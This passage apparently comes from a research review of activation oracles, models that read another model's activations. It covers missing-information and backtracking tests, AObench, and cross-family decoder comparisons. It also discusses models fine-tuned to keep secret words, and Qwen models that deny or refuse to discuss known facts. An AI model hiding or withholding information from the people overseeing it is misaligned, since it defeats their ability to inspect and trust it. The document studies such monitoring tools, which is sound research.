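The third task used problems with missing information. One version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and another gave only its floor area. After each version, the researchers made the subject process the same neutral words, such as "That means we only need to". The activations on those words should still have differed because the earlier text did. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. But without a probe on the same activations, we can't tell whether they contained that information.

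The oracles did slightly better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack (stop and reconsider its reasoning). About 10 percent of their answers were correct and specific, but that share fell to about 5 percent after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.

For 15 of the successes, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the subject backtracked for a different reason, while the tokens the oracle read stayed the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. In one, the subject originally checked 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to the digits, but "units digit" appeared in the text just before the tokens it read.

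One success can't be due to text recovery. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the subject's activations. The reply looked normal, and a language model that read it noticed no change, but the oracle described thoughts about the mysteries of the sea. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may add a similar constant direction, which would explain why oracles do better on such models than on ordinary ones.

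### Censored topics

Qwen models know facts about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs, but often deny or refuse to discuss them. An oracle could in principle read these facts from the subject's activations while the subject gives a censored reply, but an oracle made from Qwen already knows the same facts.

Jakkli and colleagues asked three questions about each topic, such as whether the model was hiding information. The oracle detected censorship in five of its nine answers with activations and in seven without them. An ordinary Qwen given only the text of the conversation also detected it in five.

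Nine answers are too few to rank the three methods, but the activations clearly weren't necessary. The researchers think training as an oracle partly undid Qwen's censorship, so the oracle revealed facts the subject would have withheld. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), concludes that the oracle's own knowledge dominated. The researchers recommend testing every oracle without activations as a standard check.

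### AObench and better training

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of 11 tests for oracles that combines several of these tasks. It includes versions of the arithmetic, sycophancy and missing-information tasks, as well as tasks involving secret words and fictional people. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ, as they should if it reads more than the tokens.

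They also changed the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split samples of the subject's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part. The oracle had to answer them from the activations of the first part. They instructed Claude to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausible to answer from its activations.

Replacing the LatentQA examples with these questions raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Further changes, such as supplying activations from five neighboring layers and injecting them at twice the strength, raised it to 0.435. The oracles' score for avoiding false claims rose from 69 to 85 percent. The researchers consider the oracles substantially easier to use but only marginally more capable.

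The amount of input also made a large difference. On a backtracking task graded out of five, the original oracle scored 1.26 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The 2.10 was higher than the score of an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text, but Qwen3-8B had no special training for the task.

Bauer and colleagues tried a fairer control early in the project. They trained a copy of the model on the same objective but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They are too unsure of this run to treat it as strong evidence, but the result would make sense because a copy with the text can compute the same activations itself. They also found that an oracle trained on one narrow task could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it.

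### How this affects the cross-model comparisons

Neither AObench nor the tests with secrets or fictional people include decoders from other families. The comparisons that do include them vary in how susceptible they are to the two errors.

| Comparison | Could text recovery hide a gap? | Could shared knowledge favor the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Belinda Li and colleagues | No, there is no input text | Unlikely, because the reference descriptions don't come from the subject |
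| Whole activations, Belinda Li and colleagues | Partly, but a large gap remained | Unlikely |
| Effects of patching, Belinda Li and colleagues | All decoders had the text | Yes |
| Removing a hint, Belinda Li and colleagues | Not relevant, because there were no activations | Yes, this explains the whole gap |
| Llama to Ministral, Millicent Li and colleagues | Yes, but a large gap remained | Very little |
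| Llama to Qwen, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Yes | Very little |
| Llama and Mistral to Qwen, Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Very little |

Shared knowledge matters most when the correct answer is whatever the subject would do, as in the patching and hint tasks. A copy of the subject scores higher on those tasks, but its higher score isn't evidence that it reads the activations better.

Ministral scored 8 percent on Llama's activations. A lack of knowledge can't explain this, because Ministral answered 68 percent of the attribute questions correctly from the text alone, slightly more than Llama did. Its $k$ was high, so the low score means that $r$ was very low. Ministral couldn't recover even the name of the country or the athlete from Llama's vectors.

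The other error is a greater risk for the small gaps between Qwen and the subjects' own copies. The test questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* are all about the input text, so the results show only that Qwen can recover the content of a passage about as well as a copy of Llama can. If the copy were much better at reading something Llama had added, such as a belief about the user or a plan for its reply, these questions wouldn't reveal it.

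The test by Zhao and colleagues also measures text recovery, although a separate model answers the questions from the decoder's reconstruction. This keeps the decoder's own knowledge out of the answering stage and makes mistakes easier to trace. Qwen3-0.6B, which is about 40 times smaller than Mistral-Small-24B, scored 52.0 on Mistral's activations after preference training, compared with 51.6 for a LatentQA copy of Mistral. A decoder that small can't contain most of Mistral's knowledge, so the questions evidently don't require it.

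Text recovery can also favor a stronger outside decoder, as it probably did when Vicuna-13B described entities from Vicuna-7B's activations better than Vicuna-7B could.

Millicent Li and colleagues propose a test that would avoid both errors. Researchers would collect questions on which the subject and decoder disagree, then check whether the decoder switches to the subject's answer when it receives the subject's activations. Models with implanted secrets would suit this test well. If a Llama decoder named a fine-tuned Qwen model's secret word from Qwen's activations on text that gave no hint of the word, the answer could not have come from the text or from Llama's own knowledge.
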